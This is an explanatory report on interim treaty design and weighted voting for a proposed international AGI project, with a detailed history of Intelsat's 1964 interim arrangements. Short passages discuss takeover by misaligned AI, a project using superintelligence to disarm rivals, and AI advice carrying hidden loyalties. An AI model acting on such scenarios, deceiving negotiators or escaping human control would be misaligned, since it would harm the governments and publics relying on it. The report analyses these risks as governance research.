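# Interim governance and voting in international AI development projects

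## What a shared AI project is and why its governing board matters

In debates about international AI governance, a joint project is one that several governments fund and meaningfully oversee to develop frontier AI (the most capable models of the day). Companies build such models at present, and no group of governments had publicly founded a joint project by December 2026. Several writers have proposed one. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, sets out a detailed design and includes a draft treaty in plain English. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. MacAskill modelled the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network.

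The project would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people can do. The draft treaty adds that it must do them more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. MacAskill acknowledges that this is a much higher bar than some people have in mind, and he would have a committee of experts decide, if necessary, when a system has met it. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress that could lead from AGI to superintelligence. Once AI systems can do AI research, better systems do better research, which produces still better systems.

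The board of a joint AI project would decide what the AI is, who may use it and whose instructions it follows. An inspectorate has a different kind of power. One modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors states' nuclear programmes, would judge AI systems that somebody else had made. Bodies that promote cooperation have even less power than an inspectorate. One example is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed by treaty to establish in July 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*.

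### From governing board to world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note published alongside MacAskill's design, starts from that last power. Whoever builds AGI must choose how it should behave and whom it should obey, and developers write those choices down in a model specification, which some call a constitution. Somebody must also rule on cases that the document leaves unclear and approve changes to it. The project's governing board is the most obvious candidate. If the board has that authority, it ultimately controls the project's AI systems and whatever systems the project builds next.

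This holds only if alignment is achievable, meaning that developers can get an AI system to pursue the goals they intend. If they cannot, the board cannot control the AI, and takeover by misaligned AI is among the other outcomes that Forethought lists. The board must also be able to enforce its legal authority over the machines. MacAskill worries that the United States might seize the data centres once AGI exists, and he proposes kill switches that the leaders of every founding member could use. Careful drafting of the specification does not remove the board's power, because under the draft treaty two thirds of the votes could forbid the AI to be loyal to any single country or person, and the same share could later lift the ban.

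If the intelligence explosion is big enough, AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, and the project's lead over everyone else grows into a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough superiority in technology and other resources to dominate the world completely. In examples it calls speculative, Forethought imagines a project that automates more than 99% of the economy, raises an army very rapidly, disarms every other military without bloodshed, and prevents rivals from developing superintelligence by sabotage, persuasion or force.

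The strength of this argument depends on how fast AI progress would be, how long it could continue at that pace, and how little the project would need from outsiders, all of which are unknown. Forethought considers an intelligence explosion "fairly likely", but claims only that present evidence cannot rule out a very fast, sustained and concentrated one, which the argument requires. If bottlenecks slow progress and competitors catch up, the board would run one powerful organisation among several.

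Other actors must also fail to intervene in time, and how likely that is depends on the type of developer. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company and can take it over. If a single government ran the project, other countries could threaten war or withhold essential chipmaking components until they obtained the model weights (the numerical parameters needed to run a trained model). A coalition of governments would be somewhat harder to stop because it would have more hard power than one country, could contain the whole semiconductor supply chain, and would leave fewer potential adversaries outside.

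On this reasoning, a joint project is the developer most likely to end up as a world government. Forethought still prefers it because, when several governments hold real control, the others can oppose one that becomes more authoritarian. A joint project weakens the checks that outsiders could apply and relies on checks among its members, which consist largely of the board's rules. If the project's advantage became decisive, it would determine what happened next for the world, including whether to give power back, for example by releasing the model openly.

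Forethought argues that the prospect of a world government makes six features of the first AGI project more desirable than they would otherwise be. The project would be led by a government and shared among several governments, which would form a coalition of democracies. Its governing arrangement would be explicitly interim, and its members would have fixed and weighted votes. Countries outside it would receive major benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. Forethought holds all six views weakly. It describes its note as closer to work in progress than its usual publications, and as part of a line of research that it does not currently plan to pursue. It does not argue that the features are desirable all things considered, which would mean weighing many other factors. Someone who thinks a world government is unlikely can therefore accept the reasoning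 and still want a different arrangement.

### The alternatives to a joint project

Whether a joint project is a good idea depends on what would happen without one. MacAskill compares a coalition of democracies that includes the United States with three other arrangements, and he sees these as the main considerations:

| Alternative | Advantages of a joint project | Disadvantages of a joint project |
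|---|---|---|
| A project run by the US government alone | Tighter limits on any one country's power; more legitimacy; a better chance of a formal agreement to share benefits; potentially a larger lead over competitors, with more room to pause | More bureaucracy, with a risk of falling behind or of dangerous mistakes; more parties who must keep secrets |
| Private companies under regulation | A better chance of a monopoly on AGI, hence less racing and more time to manage misalignment; potentially better information security through government involvement | More centralisation, with a risk of concentrated and abused power; less innovation |
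| A project led by the United Nations | More feasible; fewer concessions to authoritarian countries; less risk that a deadlocked Security Council holds it up | Weaker legitimacy; a smaller chance that China takes part, and so a danger of racing or conflict |

Several of these entries can be advantages or disadvantages, depending on the alternative. A joint project spreads power if the alternative is the United States acting alone, but concentrates it if the alternative is a market of competing firms. Secrets would be harder to keep than in a national project, but perhaps easier than in private companies. Much of the disagreement about joint projects is therefore about which alternative is realistic. MacAskill tentatively thinks a joint project is the most desirable of the feasible options, but says he is not confident. His main hesitations are how unusual such a regime would be, the risk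 of bureaucracy and worse decisions, and the concentration of power compared with well-regulated private development.

Bureaucracy is a safety problem for a shared AI project, because a slow project could lose its lead to less careful competitors and an incompetent one could lose control of its own AI. To reduce these risks, Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes giving the other countries meaningful influence over a relatively small number of decisions and letting the United States "call the shots day to day". This makes the project faster but weakens the internal checks that made a joint project attractive. It works only if the few shared decisions are the important ones and the other members can actually block them.

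The objection about concentrated power is harder to answer, because MacAskill wants the concentration. He would have members ban frontier training runs outside the project, so that it gains at least a short-term monopoly on AGI. A developer with no close rival can slow down during an intelligence explosion, and he thinks that pauses of only a few months each could be very valuable. But the world government scenario also requires a monopoly. Forethought replies that the private route carries a worse version of the same danger. A company's chief executive or governance structure would control its AGI, and corporate governance was neither designed nor tested for controlling political power. Forethought also expects the relevant government to intervene in a private project eventually, in haste and without partners. That reply is strongest if one firm gets far ahead. If several firms stay close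 together, competition provides some of the limits on power that a board's rules would otherwise have to provide.

Keeping the model weights secret matters because a state that stole them could go on to build more advanced systems unsafely. MacAskill chose his proposed founding members partly for this reason. Five of the nine (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) belong to the Five Eyes, who already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are included for their place in the semiconductor supply chain, so they don't offer the same reassurance about secrecy. He also suggests encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founders, if this is technically feasible, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. This would mainly protect against a member that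 tried to take everything for itself. It would do less to stop a spy inside a data centre, because the weights have to be decrypted wherever the model runs.

Choosing a democratic coalition over a UN-led project raises a question of fairness, and MacAskill concedes that his list of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". He defends it as more feasible, because global democratic governance would require the United States to give up a great deal of power, and pressing for it might cause Washington to go ahead alone. Forethought adds two more contentious arguments. The first is that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people increases the number of people with a say by eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion increases it by only one. On that scale, excluding nine people in ten matters little,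 but those excluded might reasonably choose another scale. The second rests on a survey in 24 countries about rule by a strong leader or the military. Overall, 64% of respondents thought it would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join, though opinion polls are weak evidence of how governments would behave on a board.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

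Governments discussed AI safety intensively in the autumn of 2026, and their proposals concerned oversight. On 21 September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal that 22 leaders signed. It asks UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, as Anews reported. The appeal is not binding and creates no agency, and the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it at its launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

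Britain and France signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November with seven other governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), the signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and better sharing of information about incidents, and the developers promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control. The French safety group CeSIA says the text lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

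The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected it to cover how to test models before release and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that American laboratories needed to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). At the same summit, Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI (Veja, *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*).

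In a statement that was on its website at the end of November, OpenAI called for evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for shared safety standards that developers must meet before they pass successive capability thresholds. It wants companies and nations to keep competing while agreeing on those standards, partly because it believes competition helps prevent a concentration of power. MacAskill's plan would end that competition at the frontier.

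The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament on 30 November that he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester" accord on keeping AI under human control. Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* describes the accord as still only a proposal. The governance researcher Robert Trager sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between Washington and Beijing on the pace of AI development. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, Trager (2026) recommends a new standard-setting body modelled on the boards that govern global finance.

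None of these initiatives would create a joint developer. MacAskill drafted his treaty for a moment when some event has abruptly changed political sentiment and leaders are moving quickly to set up a project. Those leaders would have to decide when to write its permanent rules. Rules written before AGI exists would govern something their drafters had never seen, but a promise to write them later might fail once some members had grown much stronger than others. The draft treaty postpones the permanent rules, which are due within five years of AGI and by 2045 at the latest. Leaders would also have to decide who holds the votes until then, and the draft gives the United States 52%.

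## What an interim arrangement contains and the case for one

An interim arrangement is a set of governing rules that states adopt for a limited time and commit to replacing with lasting rules, called the definitive arrangement. Interim terms let a project start before its members agree on everything, but whether a definitive arrangement ever follows depends partly on a few procedural clauses in the first treaty.

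### The parts of an interim treaty

An interim treaty has to settle seven matters, and MacAskill's draft settles only some of them:

| Part | What it settles | MacAskill's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Start | When the treaty takes effect, and for whom | No rule |
| Duration or trigger | The date or event that ends the interim phase | Five years after AGI or 2045, whichever is sooner |
| Duty to renegotiate | What members must do before the deadline | Make definitive arrangements |
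| Convenor | Who calls the talks, and when they open | No rule |
| Adoption | How much support the new text needs | No specific rule, but amendments need two thirds of the votes |
| Default | Which rules apply if the talks fail | No rule |
| Reserved decisions | What members may not decide during the interim phase | No list |

The gaps are unsurprising in a plain-English sketch, and MacAskill expects many of its specifics to be wrong. A government that started from the draft would still have to fill the gaps. The easiest one to fill is how the arrangement would start. If speed matters, the treaty could let governments apply it provisionally, meaning they follow it before formally approving it. Intelsat's founders allowed this in their *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966).

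An "interim" arrangement can either expire on a set date or last until it is replaced. Ozan Varol, a law professor who studies temporary constitutions, defines one as a constitution that "limits its own term and lapses at its expiration date" unless the country re-enacts it through its normal amendment procedure (quoted in Albert 2013, *New Scholarship Review*). But Varol (2016), in *Constituciones temporales*, the Spanish translation of his article "Temporary Constitutions", also includes South Africa's 1994 constitution, which was to stay in force until a permanent one replaced it. MacAskill's draft resembles the South African example because it sets a deadline for the new rules but no date on which the old ones lapse.

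### When the interim phase would end

The deadline is five years after AGI arrives or 2045, whichever is earlier. If states sign the treaty in 2028 and AGI arrives in 2030, the definitive arrangement is due by 2035, and the interim rules cover about two years before AGI and five years after it. If AGI arrives in 2044, five years would run to 2049, so the 2045 date applies. Negotiators would then have at most two years of experience with AGI, and perhaps only a few weeks.

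If AGI arrives after 2040, members will have less than five years with it before the 2045 deadline for settling the permanent rules. If it has not arrived by 2045, they must write those rules without having seen it. That defeats much of the purpose of waiting. But the fixed date keeps the interim phase from lasting forever if AGI never arrives.

If AGI arrived before 2040, the expert committee that rules on whether it exists would in effect also decide when the interim phase ends. If the committee recognised AGI in 2033 but others thought it had arrived in 2030, the interim phase would last three years longer. A member with a large interim share of the votes would benefit from a late ruling. MacAskill's text does not specify who appoints the experts, who may ask them for a ruling, or whether the board can overrule them. Appointing them is not on his list of major decisions, so it would need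 only a simple majority, which the United States would hold by itself.

The draft treaty's definition of AGI would include physical work, which would further delay the start of the five years. An AI system could automate most AI research long before it could repair a roof for less than a roofer charges, so an intelligence explosion could be well under way before the five years began. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) uses a definition limited to cognitive tasks, a standard AI would probably meet sooner.

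### What follows from the missing clauses

Without a convenor, no government has to call the talks. The board could call them, but the United States could outvote everyone else on when they open. Other members could send invitations, but the United States could decline them. A deadline for finishing does little if nobody has to start, because a government that wants delay can begin late. Intelsat's treaty avoided this by requiring the United States to convene a conference within three months of a report that had its own due date.

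The adoption rule determines whose consent the permanent rules need. If the definitive arrangement counts as an amendment, two thirds of the votes can pass it. The United States, with 52%, could block any text and would need less than 15 percentage points more to pass one. Countries outside the founding group can buy up to 23%, so the United States could in principle adopt permanent rules with their support even if all eight other founding members objected. In MacAskill's summary of his proposal, major decisions also need the agreement of two thirds of the founding members (six of the nine), but the treaty text omits that condition. If the definitive arrangement is a new treaty instead, it binds only the states that accept it, and each of them can hold out for better terms.

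The outcome if the talks fail matters even if they succeed, because every government will compare the offer in front of it with that outcome. Intelsat's interim rules remained in force until their replacement took effect. MacAskill's draft doesn't say that its interim rules would do the same, but nothing in it ends them either, so the natural reading is that they continue. A member content with 52% of the votes would then lose little by letting the deadline pass. The other members would find it hard to leave, because the draft has no withdrawal clause and the normal presumption in international law is that a state cannot quit a treaty without one.

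A lapse might not suit the smaller members any better. It would free everyone from the ban on frontier training outside the project, and half of the project's computing power would be on US territory. The treaty text also omits MacAskill's kill switches and divided model weights. To strengthen the smaller members, a default would have to change something at the deadline, such as automatically cutting the largest voting share or halting the training of more capable models until members agreed.

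MacAskill wants the project to avoid locking in major decisions where possible, but his text does not prohibit any decision during the interim phase. A two-thirds majority could release a model's weights, which nobody can recall once others have copied them, or transfer the project's intellectual property to private companies. To leave such decisions to the permanent institution, the treaty would have to forbid them during the interim phase, or at least require near unanimity.

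### The case for deciding later

The main argument for an interim arrangement is that nobody yet knows how to design a good permanent one. Forethought expects people to do much better at designing a government for a world with AGI after more thought and with AGI's help. Varol makes a similar argument about national constitutions. Drafters regularly make serious mistakes, and a temporary constitution lets a country see how a rule works before entrenching it. He also argues that people who write a constitution just after a war, revolution or crisis tend to give too much weight to immediate needs, and may sacrifice equality and basic rights for stability. This concern applies to the hurried founding that MacAskill imagines.

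Research on treaties gives the argument some empirical support. Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist, treats a limited term as a form of insurance. After states sign an agreement, events that they cannot control may change how much each of them gains from it. A state that fears being stuck with a bad bargain may refuse to sign, whereas a limited term caps its possible loss. On this theory, states should use limited terms more often when they face more uncertainty and are more averse to risk, and less often when such terms are burdensome. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) found strong support for these predictions in a random sample of agreements.

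In her later *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) describes a sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection. States had designed more than half of them to be finite, and 60% dealt with highly uncertain conditions. Uncertainty is probably not the only cause. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the laws and institutions already in place when states negotiate also have a significant effect on how long they make an agreement last. Both findings concern what governments choose, so they are weaker evidence that a replacement treaty will be fairer than the first.

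The 1962 International Coffee Agreement shows how a limited term can settle a dispute over votes. The agreement set export quotas to raise and stabilise the price of coffee, and each exporter's share of the quota also determined its voting weight. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while many African states, whose production was growing fast, wanted flexibility. Koremenos argues that the dispute would have been intractable without a limited term and a provision for renegotiation. Members changed the distribution in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and between the first and last of these agreements Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%.

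Brazil had a reason to renegotiate that the United States would lack under MacAskill's draft. The coffee agreement ended at a set time, so Brazil could keep the cartel's benefits only by negotiating a new agreement. Coffee supply and demand also changed largely for reasons no member controlled, whereas the interim board of a joint AI project would direct the research that shifts the balance of power. The interim arrangement would work badly as insurance if one member could influence the shifts it insures against.

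A government that expects to gain power has less reason to promise a renegotiation. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state which expects to grow stronger gives something up whenever it accepts terms that make a treaty harder to leave. In its work on Intelsat, whose parties all expected US technological dominance to decline, Forethought warns that the United States may be less willing to trade later influence for early control if it expects its dominance in AI to increase. Whether the United States would keep such a promise is a separate question.

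Early rules also shape later ones, which limits how much a project can postpone. In an article on "constitutional stickiness", Varol (2016) argues that starting points constrain later choices even when amendment is easy, so a country's constitution may owe more to historical accident than to a rational comparison of the alternatives. By this argument, the draft treaty's 52% would become the starting point for every later proposal, and a government that wanted 40% would have to explain the difference. An expiry date would help, because supporters of the interim rule would have to win a new vote to keep it. If there is no expiry date, drafters should avoid any interim rule they could not tolerate for much longer than planned.

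The practical argument for starting with interim terms is that states can agree on them quickly. Forethought thinks the states that founded Intelsat agreed within two years partly because the group was small and could postpone its disagreements. Varol's account of constitutions suggests why postponement helps. The harder a rule will be to repeal, the harder its opponents fight to keep it out, so a time limit lowers the stakes of each clause. The drawback of a small group is that other countries join after the founders have set the starting point. Inviting them to the definitive negotiations would make up for this only if they could vote there, which again depends on the adoption rule.

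AI advice would be useful to negotiators only if they could trust it. MacAskill's draft defines beneficial AGI partly as AI that improves the reasoning, decision-making and cooperation of individuals and groups, which could help governments find compromises they would otherwise miss. But the project's board would control that AI, so a government bargaining for a larger share might be taking advice from a system its opponents had shaped. Equal access for every delegation and independent tests for hidden loyalties would reduce this risk. Members would need to secure both in the interim treaty, before some of them lose the bargaining power to insist on them.

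A reader on LessWrong, an online forum where Forethought also posted its note on world government, raised a more radical objection. The reader assumes that AGI leads to AI takeover whether or not it is aligned, and thinks people would remain in charge only if the AGI deleted itself after helping to prevent any successor. If that is right, human negotiators cannot wait until after AGI to settle who governs it. Forethought's argument holds only if people keep control of AI long enough to use the AI's advice, which depends on alignment as well as on the treaty.

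Five years could also be a very long time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect roughly a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once AI meaningfully substitutes for human researchers. At a constant rate, a five-year interim phase would contain half a century's worth. The project might settle most of the important questions in practice before the delegates met, even if no clause settled them formally. A one-year term would reduce that risk but leave less time to learn from AGI and to negotiate.

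How serious this is depends on the pace of progress. In a note to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill writes that he now thinks a software-only intelligence explosion, one driven by better algorithms without more hardware, is more likely to be relatively muted. This has made him more hesitant about a joint project. But a muted explosion would not make five years safe, because the estimate of a century's progress in a decade holds even without a feedback loop in software.

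### Agreeing to convene

MacAskill also proposes a kind of deferral that would require no joint project. *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, another Forethought note, proposes that states agree now on when they will meet to write rules, rather than adopt interim ones.

That moment is the start of the intelligence explosion. A panel of leading experts would decide when it had begun, guided by benchmarks that could include tests of AI systems, levels of investment in AI and macroeconomic indicators. MacAskill wants the threshold early enough that AI does not yet pose a serious risk of takeover and that no country has become far more powerful than the rest, so that other states can still make effective threats. He also wants it late enough for politicians to see that an explosion may be near, and for AI to help with the deliberations. The draft treaty's clock, by contrast,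 starts only once AGI exists.

The United States would commit in advance to stop frontier AI development for one month when the panel declared the threshold crossed. During that month it would host a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused their own frontier development and refrained from aggression such as stealing model weights. The delegates would draft a series of treaties on matters that have little or no regulation at present, including:

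- limits on further AI development and on the spread of superintelligence
- new weapons of mass destruction, and newly valuable resources on Earth and in space
- the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police
- the rights, if any, of digital beings

This plan fills some of the gaps in the draft treaty by specifying a convenor and an opening date. But it has no adoption rule, and the visiting delegates would only "provide input". MacAskill expects the United States would probably still make the final decisions, as he thinks it largely did when it wrote most of the UN Charter. He does call the precise details crucial, however. If the month ended without agreement, delegates could extend the convention, but no clause would require the United States to continue its pause.

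A month is very little time for so many treaties, since Forethought regards two years as quick for Intelsat. MacAskill responds that most of the work would happen beforehand. He compares the plan to a new country's constitutional convention, whose delegates often arrive with much of the drafting done, and hopes that a planned meeting would give research institutes a reason to prepare. The pause is also short for political reasons. A country whose lead is significantly longer than a month can pause without losing it, so the United States would give up little. If its lead were only a few months, even that pause might be too much, and rivals would gain an extra month to steal model weights.

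The convention's timing works best if AI progresses at a moderate speed. If progress ran from the threshold to superintelligence in days or weeks, the intelligence explosion would be far advanced before the delegates had assembled. MacAskill thinks that very unlikely, and suggests that governments could agree in advance to begin the pause as soon as the panel rules. If progress were slow, ordinary politics could deal with the issues, and he sees no significant downside to holding the convention anyway. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed. Governments might neglect dangers that build up gradually while they wait for an explosion that never comes, or the experts might declare one because AI had passed some benchmark, even though progress was not exploding. The reader added that some countries might make larger concessions because they expect never to have to honour them.

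MacAskill thinks the strongest alternative is to write substantive regulation as soon as possible, instead of spending effort on what he calls a "buck-passing" solution. Even minimal rules might discourage racing and theft. He still prefers the convention because AI could assist it, more people would take the problem seriously by then, and the likely course of events would be clearer. This has the same weakness as the case for an interim treaty, because the leading country may need partners less by the time the extra knowledge arrives. He concedes that the United States might hold all the power soon after the convention, though it might choose to honour the agreements anyway. To make them enforceable, he suggests that the convention could require further AI development to take place through an international collaboration. The delegates would then be founding a joint project and would have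 a month to choose its interim terms.

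## Intelsat, the satellite organisation that began under an interim treaty

Intelsat's satellites carried telephone calls and television between continents. The governments that founded the organisation in August 1964 adopted interim terms for the satellites, which they would own jointly. They promised to replace those terms with permanent ones and did so eight and a half years later.

### Why the United States shared a technology it led

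The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first man into space in April 1961. Two days after that flight, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. He accepted their proposals for a moon landing and a global satellite communications system, and announced both to Congress in May. The United States was behind in the race overall but, according to Forethought, ahead in communications satellites.

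Government departments disagreed about who should own the system. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with foreign governments, and the Justice Department worried about a private monopoly. The Defense Department preferred a private owner because it feared that legislation would take too long. Congress settled the matter in August 1962 with the Communications Satellite Act, which provided for a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT). Communications carriers would hold half its shares and the general public the other half, and the president would appoint three of its 15 directors.

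Some senators filibustered the bill for several weeks. According to an interview by the COMSAT History Project, one of their concerns was that it gave the company the active role in dealing with other countries and left the State Department mainly to advise. The company was formed on 1 February 1963 (COMSAT, 1978).

The act required COMSAT to work with other countries, although the United States could have built the system alone. At the beginning of 1964, no other country had launched a communications satellite. American diplomats thought European governments were "many years" from launching a competitive system, according to the State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*, written for a meeting in Rome that February. COMSAT raised $200 million in its first share sale, and it had ordered Intelsat's first satellite before any foreign government signed. Forethought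 finds that the United States faced no substantial foreign pressure to share the project and had no serious plan for sharing it until after committing to do so.

The motive was largely political. Washington wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did, and a system imposed by Americans would have been poor propaganda. The likely alternative was a network run by AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States. AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poorer regions because most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe. It was also developing medium-altitude satellites. These move across the sky, so a network needs many of them and expensive ground stations to track them. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the Earth, so simpler stations can use it.

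Forethought adds that the American military preferred geostationary satellites, but letters from the time cast doubt on this. In May 1964 Chet Holifield, a congressman whose subcommittee was holding hearings on the subject, wrote to President Johnson about the Pentagon's plans. In the letter, which is in a collection of State Department documents, he describes a medium-altitude system and warns that a geostationary one would not meet the military's specifications. The political reasons for choosing geostationary satellites don't depend on the Pentagon's preference.

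The United States needed some foreign consent. A global network required ground stations in other countries and radio frequencies allocated by an international body in which each country had one vote.

### Small talks, outside the United Nations

Within a month of the act, the US government had decided to leave the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations. It feared that the Soviet Union would use UN talks to cause delay. It also wanted weighted voting, in which members cast different numbers of votes, and expected developing countries to favour one vote per state. The strongest opposition was likely to come from European governments protecting their cable and radio links with their colonies, and the US wanted to deal with them directly.

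The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised their technology was not good enough and decided to bargain together instead. COMSAT preferred to meet them one at a time, but in March 1964 Ambassador Ortona replied on the European group's behalf that its members were "determined to negotiate in common". The United States insisted on bringing Canada, Japan and Australia into the talks as a counterweight. Forethought thinks negotiating with a European bloc was faster than a series of bilateral talks would have been.

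The United States had proposed talks to the Soviet Union in February 1963, and the Soviets accepted a year later. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, recommended waiting until June. By then, he wrote, negotiations with the Europeans should have advanced far enough that the "risks of Soviet participation would be minimal". In Geneva, the Soviet delegates objected that the plan based American control on telephone traffic and took little account of television, and that the organisation could impose onerous terms on countries that joined after the first six months. The Americans answered that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years.

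Although the United States publicly sought a single global system, it timed the talks so that its main rival could comment on the terms only once they were largely settled. The treaty opened for signature on 20 August 1964 with 19 prospective members. Fifteen signed, and it took effect for 11 of them, according to Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010).

### How the interim committee voted

The treaty created an Interim Communications Satellite Committee to run the system and made COMSAT the manager. Each signatory had a percentage quota that determined its share of the costs and ownership and its number of votes. The founders estimated the costs at $200 million. A signatory needed a quota of at least 1.5 percent for its own seat on the committee, so signatories with smaller quotas, such as Spain (1.1 percent) and the Netherlands (1.0 percent), had to pool them with others to share one.

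The negotiators based the quotas on expected use of the satellites, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls of more than two thousand kilometres, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

Forethought gives the initial US quota as 60.1%, but the 1964 text in the UK Treaty Series has 61.0%, and the 19 quotas add up to exactly 100% only with that figure. Countries that joined later could receive at most 17% between them, with everyone else's quota shrinking in proportion, so the United States would keep at least 83% of its original share. On the treaty's figure that leaves 50.6%, slightly above the 50.5% that Forethought reports and slightly below the 52% in MacAskill's draft. If the starting share had been 60.1%, the minimum would have been 49.9% and the United States could have lost its majority.

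Most decisions needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could make them alone. But fourteen matters needed more, including:

- the type of satellite system
- budgets and large contracts
- launches
- the price of using the satellites
- financial terms for new members
- COMSAT's pay as manager

On the listed matters, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5. The United States had 61 votes, so approval required at least 73.5. The other members had 39 votes in total, so they could not pass anything on the list without American support. The committee could meet only if members holding at least 69.5 votes were present, which meant the United States could not hold a meeting alone but could prevent one by staying away.

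If no agreement had emerged after 60 days, the extra requirement on some of these matters fell from 12.5 to 8.5. Suppose that the committee had to approve a launch for the first global system, and that every European member objected. With the quotas of 1964, different groups of supporters would have fared as follows:

| Supporters of the launch | Votes | Passes at first (73.5 needed) | Passes after 60 days (69.5 needed) |
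|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 61.0 | No | No |
| United States and Britain | 69.4 | No | No |
| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | No | Yes |
| United States, Britain and France | 75.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone except the United States | 39.0 | No | No |

Canada had 3.75 votes, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2.0, exactly 8.5 in total. With their support the Americans were still four votes short of the first threshold, so they needed European support. France or Germany, with 6.1 votes each, would have been enough, as would Italy and Switzerland together. After 60 days the Americans no longer needed any European votes. The fit is so exact that the drafters very probably chose 8.5 for this purpose. A united Europe could delay the first system but not stop it. In such a dispute the Americans needed Canada, Australia and Japan, so Japan could have blocked the launch with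 2% of the votes.

This override covered only four of the 14 matters: the choice of satellite system, budgets, contracts and launches. It also applied only to the first experimental satellites and to basic global coverage, so decisions on later improvements always needed the full 12.5 votes. The exact fit would not last either, because each new member reduced the three partners' quotas, and they would then need a newcomer's votes as well. But new members also made the 12.5 votes easier to reach, since these were about a third of the votes outside the United States at the start and would have been only a quarter once newcomers held their full 17%.

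Under the treaty, members had to try to agree unanimously, and according to Forethought they usually did. This makes it hard to judge how much influence the supermajority rules gave the allies. The Americans may have adjusted their proposals to win European votes, or the Europeans may have accepted proposals they could not change. American influence also extended beyond voting, because COMSAT managed the system as well as casting the US votes. It prepared the budgets, recommended which satellites to build and selected the contractors, although the committee had to approve any contract above $500,000.

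Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965. The treaty's target was basic global coverage in late 1967. Intelsat missed that target but achieved coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing and only five years after the founders signed the treaty.

### The renegotiation

The interim treaty required the committee to make recommendations on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, in a report that represented "all shades of opinion". The committee had to consider whether to make the interim rules permanent or to set up an organisation with a general conference and an international staff. Either way, the permanent system had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments and give every party a chance to help determine policy.

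The United States presented its own proposals on 3 October 1967, in a paper included in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers*. The US wanted a governing body of about 18 members and an annual assembly of minor importance. According to the American paper *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, COMSAT would remain the manager, at least for the time being.

Abbott Washburn, who took part in the talks for the United States, told the COMSAT History Project that Intelsat had about 69 members by 1969, and that they were more interested in an international organisation than an American-dominated one. He described Intelsat up to then as "very much a creature of the United States". UK Parliament's record of the *Special Agreement concluded pursuant to Article II* (1964) lists Algeria, Ghana, Indonesia and Jamaica among the parties to the interim arrangements.

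The negotiations then went through these stages:

1. The committee delivered its report in December 1968, just before the deadline.
2. The United States convened the first conference on 24 February 1969, within the three months it was allowed. Delegates spent the month agreeing an agenda and rules for making decisions, and set up a preparatory committee.
3. The preparatory committee met three times in 1969 to reduce the number of competing proposals.
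4. At a second conference, in February and March 1970, Japan and Australia put forward a promising compromise. A working group spent the rest of the year turning it into a draft.
5. The final conference opened on 14 April 1971. Changing any part that was still unresolved took a two-thirds majority, and delegates agreed on the text in May.
6. Governments could sign from 20 August 1971, exactly seven years after the interim treaty had opened. Two thirds of the members had signed by December 1972, and the definitive arrangements took effect in February 1973.

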